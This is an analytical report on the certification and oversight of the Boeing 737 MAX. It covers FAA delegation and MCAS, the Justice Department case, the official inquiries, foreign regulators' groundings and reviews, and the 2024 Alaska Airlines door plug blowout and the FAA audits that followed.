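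The decision made sense only if the repair came quickly and the directive worked in the meantime, because no regulator would knowingly accept 15 fatal crashes from one fault. The directive, like Boeing's hazard rating, relied on pilots recognising the fault and responding in time. The Lion Air crew had just failed to do so, and the crew on the plane's previous flight had needed a third pilot's help. The FAA made this judgement itself rather than delegating it. Its staff estimated the risk, and its managers decided that they could tolerate it for a while.

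In January 2019 Boeing was still telling the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were valid. In February a draft FAA review noted gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS, but found no breach of the rules. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed a month later, and the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after the other aviation authorities had.

### The criminal case against Boeing

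In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted the conspiracy in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on pursuing a charge while the company meets certain conditions (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the speeds at which MCAS could operate, and that the manuals and training material left out MCAS as a result.

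The admission confirms that the agency relied on false information when it approved the training. It does not cover the hazard rating or the choice of a single sensor, and it does not show that Boeing's senior managers knew of the deception. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Forkner, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

The agreement with Boeing broke down in May 2024, when the Justice Department determined that the company had failed to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025 the department, now under the Trump administration, agreed not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety measures. Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant, whereas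 the government might have insisted on an independent monitor.

The Justice Department argued that a jury might let Boeing escape further punishment. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, holding that he could not block the dismissal merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest (Michigan Public, 2025). He nevertheless wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (The Daily Record, *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case*, 2026). The case therefore ended before a jury could test the evidence against the company.

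Some of the victims' families appealed, but on 31 March 2026 a three-judge panel ruled that they had no legal standing to challenge the deal (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Denies Bid to Revive Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Within two weeks the families had asked the full appeals court to review that ruling, arguing that it would let corporate defendants game the courts (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

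## How far was delegation to blame?

No court decided whether delegation contributed to the 737 MAX crashes, so the best evidence comes from official inquiries. Five are relevant, and they disagree largely because they had different tasks and looked at different evidence.

### What each inquiry set out to do

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months. It held five hearings, conducted two dozen official interviews and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, so its staff could read what Boeing's engineers had written to each other at the time. They concluded that "excessive" delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight. But the Democratic majority's staff prepared the report alone. They also examined only Boeing's ODA, so their findings don't show how well the programme works at other manufacturers.

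In April 2019 Elaine Chao, the Transportation Secretary, created a Special Committee of five aviation safety experts to review the certification process. They spent about six months meeting FAA officials, Boeing engineers, unions and trade associations, and called their approach "collaborative, not investigatory". The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2020) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, that the FAA had chosen its level of involvement appropriately, and that delegation was effective.

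A week before the Special Committee's report came out, leaders of the House committee cited messages in which Boeing employees called the MAX a "joke" and discussed hiding problems from regulators. According to MarketBeat's *Group finds aircraft approval process safe despite crashes* (2020), reporters were told that the Special Committee's charter did not cover email traffic. That was a fair account of its task, but a panel that relied heavily on briefings from Boeing and the FAA was unlikely to discover anything Boeing had hidden from the FAA.

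The FAA chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of members from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, on 1 June 2019. The panel studied only the certification of the flight control system. It found that the FAA could not properly assess Boeing's proposed certification work on MCAS because the agency knew too little about the system and had only "limited involvement", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel also reported undue pressure on members of Boeing's ODA unit.

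The NTSB's September 2019 recommendations dealt with the assumptions behind safety assessments and the effect of several simultaneous alerts on pilots. Both issues concern how to assess a hazard, regardless of who assesses it. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general called for risk-based oversight, which also assumes that delegation will continue.

### Did Boeing's ODA staff lack independence?

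The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in which members of Boeing's unit failed to represent the FAA's interests. One was the agreement to play down MCAS as a new function. In the other three, the committee found no evidence that members told the FAA about the slow simulator test, the worries about false readings and repeated activation, or the sensor-disagreement alert that did not work. The committee's staff conceded that not all of this broke FAA rules or guidance.

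The member who worried about MCAS was independent enough to argue with his colleagues, especially the test pilots who discounted his concerns, but he was not required to report the disagreement to the FAA. The member who went along with the plan to play down MCAS is better evidence of a conflict of interest.

Two surveys suggest that the pressure went beyond these individuals. Boeing surveyed its unit members in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and a whistleblower gave the results to the committee. The MITRE Corporation, a contractor, surveyed employees of the FAA's Aviation Safety Organization and interviewed executives, staff and outsiders. Its draft report is dated 28 February 2020.

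| Survey | Respondents | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2016 | ODA unit members | 39% perceived undue pressure; 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it |
| FAA, 2020 | Employees of the whole safety organisation | 49% believed that the agency would not address safety concerns; 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report them; 43% were critical of how the FAA delegates |
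| FAA, 2020 | Employees of its Aircraft Certification Service | 54% were critical of how the FAA delegates; 56% saw too much outside influence on the agency, with an effect on safety |

The committee's staff described two of the survey results inconsistently. They wrote in one place that 39% of Boeing's respondents "perceived" undue pressure and in another that 39% of unit members had "experienced" it. The first version claims less and is safer to rely on. The staff also gave two versions of the FAA result, that 43% thought the agency delegated too much and that 43% thought it did not delegate appropriately. An engineer who wanted the FAA to delegate more of its routine work could agree with the second statement and reject the first.

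Neither set of percentages shows how often the pressure occurred, how severe it was, or whether it changed a finding. A manager asking for a document by Friday and a manager demanding a signature could both count as pressure. People with grievances may be more likely to answer a survey, while people who fear retaliation may avoid it or give reassuring answers, so the true figures could be higher or lower. No comparable figure exists for the older system, in which the FAA approved each designee, so the results can't show that ODA made the pressure worse.

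Boeing's survey is more useful than the FAA's for explaining the crashes, because hindsight could not have influenced the answers. The FAA's employees answered after months of public criticism of their agency. Certification staff also had a stake in the question, since delegation affects their jobs, but they were best placed to see how it worked.

### What Boeing withheld

Boeing told the House committee that it had found no record of giving the FAA any internal document that mentioned the slow simulator reaction. The company had a large financial reason to keep MCAS from attracting attention. Its December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines obliged it to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost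 Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Boeing would have had the same incentive to mislead the FAA if government engineers had made every finding. A manufacturer can mislead a regulator even if it delegates nothing, as the deception Boeing later admitted concerned pilot training, which the FAA's own staff evaluated.

However, withholding information does more damage under delegation. As the U.S. Department of Transportation's Special Committee explained, what Boeing told the FAA early on helped determine which parts of the certification the agency kept. A company can therefore influence who checks a system by making it sound routine. Delegation also gave the FAA another way to learn what Boeing had not disclosed, since the agency had representatives inside the company, but the FAA did not require them to pass on what they learned.

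### When FAA managers overruled specialists

The House staff gave two examples of managers overruling specialists who had judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and in breach of the regulations. One concerned lightning protection on the 787, and the other a rudder cable on the MAX. MITRE's main conclusion from its survey and interviews was that the way senior leaders handled industry pressure lay "at the heart" of the safety organisation's cultural problems. Nearly half of the survey respondents disagreed that the FAA based its safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure.

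Ending delegation would not cure the weakness these cases show. If FAA managers give way to manufacturers, a manufacturer could still press them to overrule an assessment done inside the agency. But neither dispute concerned MCAS. Nobody had explained the danger of MCAS to the FAA's specialists, so they were hardly in a position to raise an objection that managers could overrule. Overruling is therefore a poor explanation for how MCAS got through certification, even if it shows a good deal about the agency.

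### Were the rules themselves wrong?

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House staff concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules needed fixing. The Special Committee gave this view some support. It wrote that the FAA's rules had not required tests of MCAS for combinations of mechanical and human failures, and that some assumptions about pilots' performance and training might no longer be accurate. It also found that nobody had been required to assess the risk of the aircraft's systems and crew as a whole.

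The rules for derivative designs, meaning new versions of an approved aircraft, are harder to judge. The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a new type certificate, instead of an amended one, would have brought more scrutiny or a safer aircraft. The experts consistently said no. Amending a certificate is normal practice. The FAA had amended the 737's certificate 13 times since 1967, and the certificate for the Airbus A320 family had been amended 43 times.

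Still, the experts' answer is hard to reconcile with the MAX's cockpit alerts. Airliners newly certified since 1982 have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which warnings to deal with first. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without one. The rules for derivatives allow exceptions to newer requirements, and the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that installing the system on the MAX would be impractical and expensive. An applicant for a new certificate must meet the requirements in force on the date it applies, so a new certificate could have produced a different aircraft, one with this system. The House staff thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents, but that is only a possibility.

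The review for an amended certificate concentrates on what has changed, so the applicant's description of its changes is especially important. Boeing listed 12 significant changes for the MAX, including a reshaped tailcone and a longer nose landing gear. MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions".

These exceptions and the weak guidance on reaction times would have applied to an FAA engineer as much as to a Boeing employee, so part of what happened was due to faulty rules rather than delegation.

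### The defence of delegation and its critics

The Special Committee defended delegation partly by pointing out that the FAA had about 7,500 designees and only about 1,340 staff in its Aircraft Certification Service. The committee agreed with the agency that certification would fall behind without delegation, and added that the delays would hold back technology that makes flying safer. It also argued that engineers who leave industry for government gradually lose touch with the latest designs.

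The panel rejected the term "self-certification". It pointed out that the person in charge of an ODA unit must have at least five years' experience working with the FAA on similar projects. The panel also recalled that Congress had considered the objection in 1973, when Congressman Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The NTSB's chairman replied that the problems he had seen generally came from how the FAA had implemented delegation, not from the concept.

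For the MAX, the Special Committee counted 93 certification plans and found that the FAA initially kept 58 and delegated 35. The inspector general's count differs slightly, but both show that the FAA kept most of the plans at first. The committee stressed that the agency delegated the flight control system late.

Democrats were unconvinced by the report. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Chao the next day, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020) summarised her view by saying that the report "falls short". Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said its investigation had already found "multiple junctures" at which certification had failed, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*. But Sam Graves, the House committee's senior Republican, called the report unbiased and said it dispelled the idea that the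 certification system was broken, according to Air Freight News' *Senators Sam Graves & Garret Graves comment on expert review* (2020).

The workload argument is persuasive for cabin panels and other routine items, but it doesn't justify delegating a new software function that can move the tail without a command from the pilot. The panel was also too confident about the existing safeguards. It wrote that controls within ODA units guarded against undue pressure, yet it recommended that the FAA and industry address concerns about such pressure. It also asked the FAA to clarify how and when its specialists should talk directly with unit members, which suggests that this communication was not working well.

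Its account of the MAX weakens the claim that Boeing approved MCAS by itself. But if the FAA reviewed the flight control system for years before delegating it, the agency's own engineers also missed the danger.

### Would FAA engineers have caught the fault?

Even if the FAA had kept final approval of the two safety analyses it delegated in the last months before certification, its engineers would still have had the same poor documents and the same guidance.

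FAA engineers would probably have approved the same documents on MCAS, as an earlier case suggests. In 2013 the FAA grounded the 787 after two of the aircraft's lithium batteries caught fire. The NTSB investigated one of the fires and concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had failed to consider the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA's review had missed the omission. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the Joint Authorities Technical Review found the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. After the Lion Air crash, when the agency knew what MCAS could do, its draft review still found no breach of the rules.

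With better information, the FAA might have acted differently. Its review of the MAX for return to service (FAA, 2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated activation as the first two safety issues. Both had worried the Boeing unit member, who understood the design, years before the crashes. An FAA engineer with the same knowledge could have asked the same questions, and the agency could have refused approval until Boeing answered them with a test.

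Delegation therefore probably mattered less because of who signed the final documents than because of how little the FAA had learned by then. Taking back the final approvals would have taught the agency little more. A rule requiring unit members to report safety concerns and adverse test results directly to the FAA would have been far cheaper than replacing Boeing's 1,399 unit members with officials, and it would have brought both the engineer's questions and the slow simulator test to the agency's attention. It is less certain that the FAA would have acted on them, since in December 2018 its managers let the MAX keep flying despite an estimate of 15 future crashes.

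## Why did foreign regulators review the 737 MAX themselves?

A country must approve an airliner before its own airlines can fly it, but few governments could repeat a certification that takes years. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it first, and other countries then validate that decision. A validating authority may accept the certificate largely as it stands or recheck parts of the design. It may also refuse approval or ask for more data, according to The Telegraph India's *Trump threatens 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft*, which covers a later dispute.

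Bilateral agreements determine how much checking the second authority does. An agreement between the United States and the European Union governed the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) work on the MAX. Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA on the same day in June 2012. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), its team concentrated on the main new features it knew of, new compliance problems and differences between European and American rules. The team looked closely at the engines, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled spoilers on the wings, and at issues such as false airspeed readings, cybersecurity and tyre failures.

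EASA did not single out MCAS because, it says, nobody had adequately presented the software to it as new or critical. That explanation is convenient for an agency that missed the danger, but it is consistent with the Joint Authorities Technical Review's finding that the FAA's own knowledge was fragmentary. EASA validated the first MAX model in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it, and a longer one in October 2018, the month of the Lion Air crash. When the FAA issued its emergency directive after the crash, EASA endorsed and published it the same day. EASA could legally have asked its own questions about MCAS throughout this period, but it had little reason to suspect that it should.

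### The groundings of March 2019

On Monday 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian crash, China's aviation regulator ordered the country's airlines to stop flying the MAX. The order covered 96 aircraft, more than a quarter of the world fleet of that model, according to AIN (2019). In a statement quoted in DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019), the regulator said the accidents had "some degree of similarity" because both involved newly delivered aircraft and happened during take-off. It also cited its principle of zero tolerance for safety hazards. Indonesia, where the first aircraft had crashed, halted MAX flights the same day.

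The FAA took the opposite course that Monday. It told other authorities that it was reviewing Boeing's planned changes to MCAS, the sensor signals and pilot training, and it saw no evidence from the crashes that justified acting against the aircraft. Park and Whitley (2019) reported in *Boeing Crisis Escalates as 737 MAX Is Barred From Australia and Singapore* that the two countries barred the MAX on Tuesday. EASA followed later that day, banning flights by European airlines and flights by foreign airlines into, out of and within the EU. It cited the similarities between the accidents and how unusual it was for so new an aircraft to have two fatal crashes in less than six months. It also gave its lack of direct access to the investigation as a reason for caution.

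American regulators repeated their support for the aircraft after the European ban, according to Fortune (2019). Canada's transport minister had also called a grounding premature on Tuesday, but after receiving new information he closed Canadian airspace to the MAX on Wednesday 13 March. President Trump announced the American grounding that afternoon. China, the EU and Canada had all acted before the FAA, though Japan waited until Thursday.

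The FAA said it was waiting for evidence linking the two accidents, whereas China and EASA thought the resemblance was enough. Either policy is defensible in general, since airlines were making about 8,600 MAX flights a week and most accidents do not reveal a design fault. But the FAA had a stronger reason than most foreign authorities to treat a second crash as a warning, because it had made an unpublished estimate of future MAX crashes in December.

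The FAA was also in a more awkward position than other regulators because it had certified the aircraft and kept it flying after the first crash. Grounding the MAX meant admitting that the agency might have been wrong. Boeing's chief executive had also assured Trump by telephone that the aircraft was safe. How much either consideration influenced officials is unknown. Inconvenience to airlines is a weaker explanation, because American carriers had about 70 of the aircraft, fewer than Chinese carriers had.

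### What EASA tested for itself

On 1 April 2019 EASA told the FAA what it wanted to examine before the MAX could fly in Europe again. It would review the changes to MCAS and look for similar weaknesses in the rest of the flight control system and in connected equipment, such as the autopilot and cockpit displays. About 20 experts worked on this for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020).

The team first asked why the aircraft needed MCAS. EASA's flight tests confirmed that the MAX needed the software to comply fully with the rules on stability and stalling, but stayed stable and could land safely without it. Boeing had therefore given software of limited value enough control over the aircraft to crash it.

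EASA then audited Boeing and Collins Aerospace, which supplied the flight control computer, to check whether their engineers were following proper development methods. It also reviewed the redesigned software, which stops any unintended nose-down command that a crew could not easily correct by hand. EASA was satisfied that no single failure, including a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, could now cause a runaway stabiliser like those in the accidents.

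The work also revealed that damage to one bundle of wires between the cockpit and the tail could have moved the stabiliser without a command. The original installation did not comply with the wire separation rules that should have prevented this, and Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft returned to service.

In Boeing's engineering simulator, EASA's pilots flew a number of failures that the company had already analysed, and some of the results differed from those in Boeing's documents. None revealed an unsafe condition. Two other checks did lead to restrictions:

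- Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an autopilot fault within half a second when it calculated the lowest height at which they could use the autopilot. EASA found the evidence for this inadequate and based the limit on one second.
- Some airports have approaches that require an aircraft to follow an exceptionally precise path. Boeing had not run suitable tests of how a failed sensor would affect them. EASA ran its own in a simulator, was not fully satisfied, and prohibited these approaches.

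The half-second figure, like the four-second assumption behind MCAS, was a human reaction time that Boeing had relied on without good evidence. EASA concluded that the problems with Boeing's methods on MCAS "were not an isolated case". This was probably the most important finding of the wider review, because an authority that checked only the repair to MCAS would have missed it.

### Where the authorities disagreed

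The FAA, EASA, Transport Canada and Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, did much of the work together, and a joint board with members from all four assessed pilot training. Their main requirements were therefore similar. EASA required the new flight control software, a working sensor-disagreement alert on every aircraft, the wiring change and revised manuals. Before each aircraft re-entered service, it also required a test of the sensors and a flight without passengers. Pilots had to complete special training, including time in a simulator.

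The sharpest disagreement was over the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. On the MAX, a single bad sensor could set it off, and it shook for almost the entire Ethiopian flight. Canada wanted to let pilots silence a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker. It required coloured caps on the breakers so that pilots could find them quickly, FlightGlobal reported. EASA also allowed pilots to pull the breaker. Its simulator sessions had shown that the crew's workload was excessive after a sensor failure.

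The FAA refused, though Aviation Week's *Transport Canada To Unground Boeing 737 MAX On Jan. 20* describes a split inside the agency. Its flight operations experts agreed with the Canadians, but its certification staff feared that a pilot might pull the wrong breaker or stop watching the instruments. Administrator Steve Dickson, a former 737 pilot, backed the certification staff. Their worry was reasonable, because the breakers were on a panel above and behind the pilots. ANAC also declined to adopt Canada's approach. This looks like an honest disagreement over which distraction is worse, and the rule that sounds stricter may not have been the safer one.

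Canada issued its own directive instead of adopting the American one. Canada changed the procedure for altimeters that disagree and set requirements for additional crew training in a separate order. Transport Canada (2021) also claimed that its experts had been "instrumental in guiding the aircraft design changes". If so, the FAA's own terms include some Canadian contributions that are not identified as Canadian.

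EASA's most ambitious request was for better angle-of-attack data. The redesigned MAX compared readings from its two sensors, but when they disagree, a computer can't always identify which one is wrong. EASA and Boeing agreed on an improvement that would come first to the 737-10 and later to aircraft already in service. Patrick Ky, EASA's executive director, said Boeing had committed to the extra work "at our insistence", according to CGTN's *Boeing 737 MAX safe to return to service in Europe, regulator says* (2021).

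EASA also compromised. It found several weaknesses in the 737's old cockpit alerting system but accepted new written procedures and a promise from Boeing to study the problem within a year. Requiring a modern system would have meant a much longer grounding, and EASA noted that the previous generation of 737s had flown extensively with the old one without evidence that it was unsafe.

### When the aircraft returned

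The American and Canadian directives came exactly two months apart (Government of Canada, 2021). Canada reopened its airspace to commercial MAX flights two days after issuing its directive. Brazil had also cleared the aircraft by the time EASA did, according to Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies* (2021), and the UK lifted its ban at the same time as EASA.

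| Authority | Grounded | Return to service | Time after the FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | – |
| Brazil | 13 March 2019 | Before 27 January 2021 | Less than 10 weeks |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | 9 weeks |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 10 weeks |
| United Kingdom | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 10 weeks |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 13 January 2023 | Nearly 26 months |

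Ten weeks is a modest delay after a grounding of 20 months, and engineering work did not take up all of it. EASA published its proposed terms on 24 November 2020, six days after the FAA's decision, and then held a 28-day public consultation. The foreign reviews may have added more delay than the table shows, because the FAA was working with the other authorities before November and their questions could have slowed its own decision. The delay in China was much longer, but its length alone is poor evidence that Chinese engineers had found another danger, since EASA had examined the aircraft in detail and judged it safe two years earlier.

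### Why a second review was possible

EASA had engineers who could follow Boeing's safety analyses and pilots who could fly the tests. A small country's aviation authority might have had the same doubts without being able to investigate them.

EASA also needed cooperation from Boeing, which held the safety analyses and the engineering simulator. The pandemic restricted European pilots' access to the simulator, so for one type of failure EASA had to rely partly on tests by the other authorities and put off completing its own until after the aircraft returned to service.

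Boeing had a strong reason to cooperate because, without EASA's approval, it could not sell the MAX to European airlines, and other airlines could not fly it to Europe. Ky said that EASA had worked "in full independence of Boeing or the Federal Aviation Administration", according to ARY News' *Boeing 737 MAX safe to return to service in Europe* (2021). He was describing his own agency, but EASA's terms differed from the FAA's, which supports his claim.

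All three advantages existed in 2017, when EASA validated the MAX without spotting the danger. Its later review differed because two crashes had shown its experts where to look, and because EASA no longer let Boeing's description of the changes limit what it examined. A second regulator therefore offers limited protection against a fault the manufacturer hasn't disclosed, unless the regulator chooses some of its own questions before anything goes wrong.

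### How far do other countries rely on the FAA now?

Shepardson reports in *Les États-Unis et l'Europe sur le point d'approuver les Boeing 737 MAX* that the crashes damaged relations between the FAA and EASA and led the Europeans to examine Boeing's designs more closely. By June 2026, senior officials at both agencies said relations had improved markedly. The agencies were working on an agreement to share certification data, and the FAA's deputy administrator expected EASA to validate the two remaining MAX models when the FAA certified them or very soon afterwards. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reported that the agencies also promised to streamline approvals of new aviation technology, with regular reviews by their leaders.

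The FAA certified the smallest model, the MAX 7, in August 2026 and the 737-10 on 20 October. The 737-10 has the improvement EASA had asked for, which took more than five years to arrive. Its software calculates an additional angle of attack from other flight data, so it can recognise and ignore a false sensor reading, according to Up in the Sky's *‘Nieuw’ vliegtuig Boeing mag nu officieel de lucht in* (2026). EASA's request was not the only reason for the improvement. By then the FAA also required an enhanced system, citing American legislation and NTSB recommendations, as CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports. Boeing, which had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026, says the system will become standard across the family.

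Other countries can require their own approval of a model the FAA has certified. The Canadian airline WestJet expects to receive the first 737-10s in early 2027, but only if Canada also approves the model, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*.

Canada's approval of another American manufacturer's aircraft has become the subject of a trade dispute. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump to ‘decertify’ Canadian aircraft amid Gulfstream dispute* (2026) reported that on 29 January 2026 Trump declared the United States was "decertifying" all aircraft made in Canada until Canada certified four Gulfstream business jets, and threatened a 50% tariff. The FAA and EASA had both approved one of the four, the G800, the previous April. More than 5,000 Canadian-made aircraft were in service on the American register, though a White House official said any action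 would apply only to new ones. Existing regulations appear to let the FAA revoke a certificate only for safety reasons, and airline officials warned that revoking one for economic reasons would give other countries a powerful weapon.

The quarrel resumed after trade talks collapsed in August. Trump claimed that Canada had held up Gulfstream for ten years to protect a Canadian competitor, a claim that BNN Bloomberg's *Fact check* (2026) judged misleading. In September he called for a ban on US sales of Bombardier jets. A country could use validation to protect its own manufacturer, and outsiders would struggle to detect this unless the authority published its technical reasons, as EASA did for the MAX. But if the exporting country responds to an unwelcome review with tariffs, the reviewing authority also has a reason to approve an aircraft before its own engineers are satisfied.

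## What did the Alaska Airlines door plug blowout show?

Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a 737-9 MAX, took off from Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024. About six minutes later, at 14,830 feet, a panel beside row 26 broke away from the fuselage and the cabin lost pressure. The rush of air pulled the shirt off a 15-year-old boy in the row in front. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely 14 minutes after the panel came off.

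The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines need for an extra emergency exit. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about three months earlier without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

### How the bolts went missing

In 2023 Boeing bought its 737 fuselages from Spirit AeroSystems, then a separate company based in Wichita, Kansas, and assembled the aircraft in Renton, Washington. Spirit had installed this plug and its bolts before the fuselage reached Renton on 31 August. The next day Boeing's workers found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. One of Spirit's suppliers had put them in, so Spirit had to correct them.

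The repair took more than two weeks. On 6 September a contract mechanic working for Spirit recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's quality staff found them "just painted over". Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another. Spirit then declared the rivets acceptable, and Boeing rejected them again. Meanwhile the aircraft kept moving down the production line, and workers fitted wall panels and seats everywhere except near the plug.

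Replacing the rivets meant opening the plug, which required taking out the four bolts. Only Boeing's door team could do this work. Boeing's procedure also called for a removal record, which would list the steps for putting everything back and trigger an inspection of the result. On 17 September somebody noted in the factory's message log that staff had to write this record before opening the plug, but nobody did. By the next morning the plug was open. The member of the 24-person door team who usually opened plugs was on leave that day and the next.

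Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no member of the door team was on duty. A photograph that Boeing employees texted each other at about 18:39 shows the plug shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions. The next day a Boeing inspector signed off the original inspection job after checking that the paperwork for the rivets was complete. She did not look at the aircraft, and wall panels already covered the plug. She had no removal record showing that anyone had opened it. Investigators never established who opened or closed the plug.

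### A production fault

Twelve stops around the frame keep a door plug from moving outwards. The plug can come off only if it slides up past the stops, and four bolts prevent that. Boeing's engineers concluded that either of the two lower bolts would have been enough on its own. With all four missing, the vibration and flexing of ordinary flights probably moved the plug upwards by fractions of an inch until it cleared the stops. A pilot walking round the aircraft before take-off could not easily have noticed that the plug had moved.

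The design therefore had a good margin of safety. Boeing had failed to build the aircraft to that design, which concerns its production certificate, not its type certificate. Inspectors found the bolts in place on all 169 of the other 737-9s they checked, whereas MCAS had been a danger on the whole MAX fleet.

A better design could still have helped. The original plug was strong enough when correctly installed, but a missing bolt was easy to overlook. Since the accident, Boeing and Spirit have developed extra catches that hold the plug even without its bolts and stop workers from fitting the wall panel until the catches are engaged. Cords will also keep any removed bolt hanging in view. In May 2025 Boeing expected to introduce these changes on new aircraft in 2026.

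The FAA oversees production differently from design. For MCAS, its engineers had to decide which certification documents to review and which to delegate. In a factory, the manufacturer's staff inspect the work, and FAA inspectors audit the quality system that is supposed to make those inspections reliable. The Boeing employee who signed off the rivet paperwork was doing one of these company inspections, not making a finding on the FAA's behalf. When Boeing built this aircraft, the FAA had five inspectors assigned to 737 production.

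### What the FAA's audits missed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight its workers needed to follow the removal procedure. It listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the board, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

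Boeing's removal procedure was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions to the record requirement than guidance on when to write a record. Boeing had revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023, the procedure came up in 16 compliance cases across Boeing's production lines. Boeing disclosed nine of them and the FAA found the other seven. In one of the disclosed cases, a wing panel had come off in flight.

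Neither kind of case normally leads to a penalty. The FAA forgoes enforcement when a company promptly reports an apparent violation and corrects it, and it uses a similar cooperative process for unintentional breaches that its inspectors find. The purpose is sound, because Boeing might have disclosed less if every admission had brought a fine. But the policy works only if the corrections prevent further violations. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's remedies, which included rewritten instructions, workshops and reminders to staff, but workers continued to remove parts without the required records. After several remedies had failed, the agency had good reason to reject another reminder and demand a simpler procedure.

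FAA audits can reveal anything from debris on the factory floor to poor training and unclear manufacturing policies, according to a staff memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). In the year to September 2023, inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton: 53 product audits, 22 by principal inspectors and one of the whole quality system. They recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which referred to the removal procedure, although 33 were in the control of manufacturing processes.

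The FAA's planning system gave inspectors little help in finding the problem. The agency rated each factory's risk to decide how many audits it needed, and Renton was in the highest category. But Boeing's output, number of models and use of suppliers would have put its factories in that category every year, whatever inspectors found. Managers could use the rating to decide how often to audit Renton, but not what to examine there. None of the inspectors interviewed knew how the system identified areas of risk. The FAA also usually destroyed its records of violations five years after closing a case, although problems with the removal procedure went back at least ten years. The NTSB recommended that the agency keep older records and build systems that can track recurring violations.

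FAA inspectors and a retired manager told investigators they knew that Boeing had a history of trouble with the procedure. If Boeing's employees had been required to pass on their concerns, the FAA could have learned a good deal about MCAS, but it already had the warnings it needed about removal records.

It is harder to say whether better oversight would have prevented the blowout. Boeing searched its production records and found 62 earlier occasions, involving 28 aircraft, when workers had opened or removed a door plug and created a removal record. The search could not find openings that nobody had recorded, so it does not show whether workers usually followed the procedure. Michael Graham, a member of the board, doubted that Boeing's systems could have prevented a similar accident even if workers had documented this removal properly.

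### The special audit and the inspector general

The FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737-9s the day after the blowout and soon sent more inspectors to Renton. Its special audit found compliance problems in Boeing's manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. In February 2024 the FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, ordered Boeing to produce a plan to address the findings, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*.

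The special audit largely confirmed what the FAA could have known from its routine audits at Renton, where manufacturing processes had also been the largest category. The agency also had warnings about Spirit. In the year to September 2023, it conducted 16 audits at Spirit's facilities to check how well Boeing controlled its supplier, plus 32 product audits, and recorded 27 alleged failures to follow quality procedures. By the third quarter of 2023, Spirit had begun a programme to improve quality after delivering fuselages to Boeing with undetected defects.

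That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General made a broader criticism in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), calling those processes "not effective". Leaders of the House transportation committee from both parties had requested the audit in November 2021, and work on it began in July 2022, before the blowout, but the auditors finished afterwards. The FAA did not use data to choose what to audit and had not designed its audits to give a comprehensive assessment, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). Shepardson's *FAA not good at overseeing Boeing* (2024) reported that the agency also had no effective system for overseeing Boeing's individual factories and had not resolved long-standing weaknesses in the company's control of suppliers.

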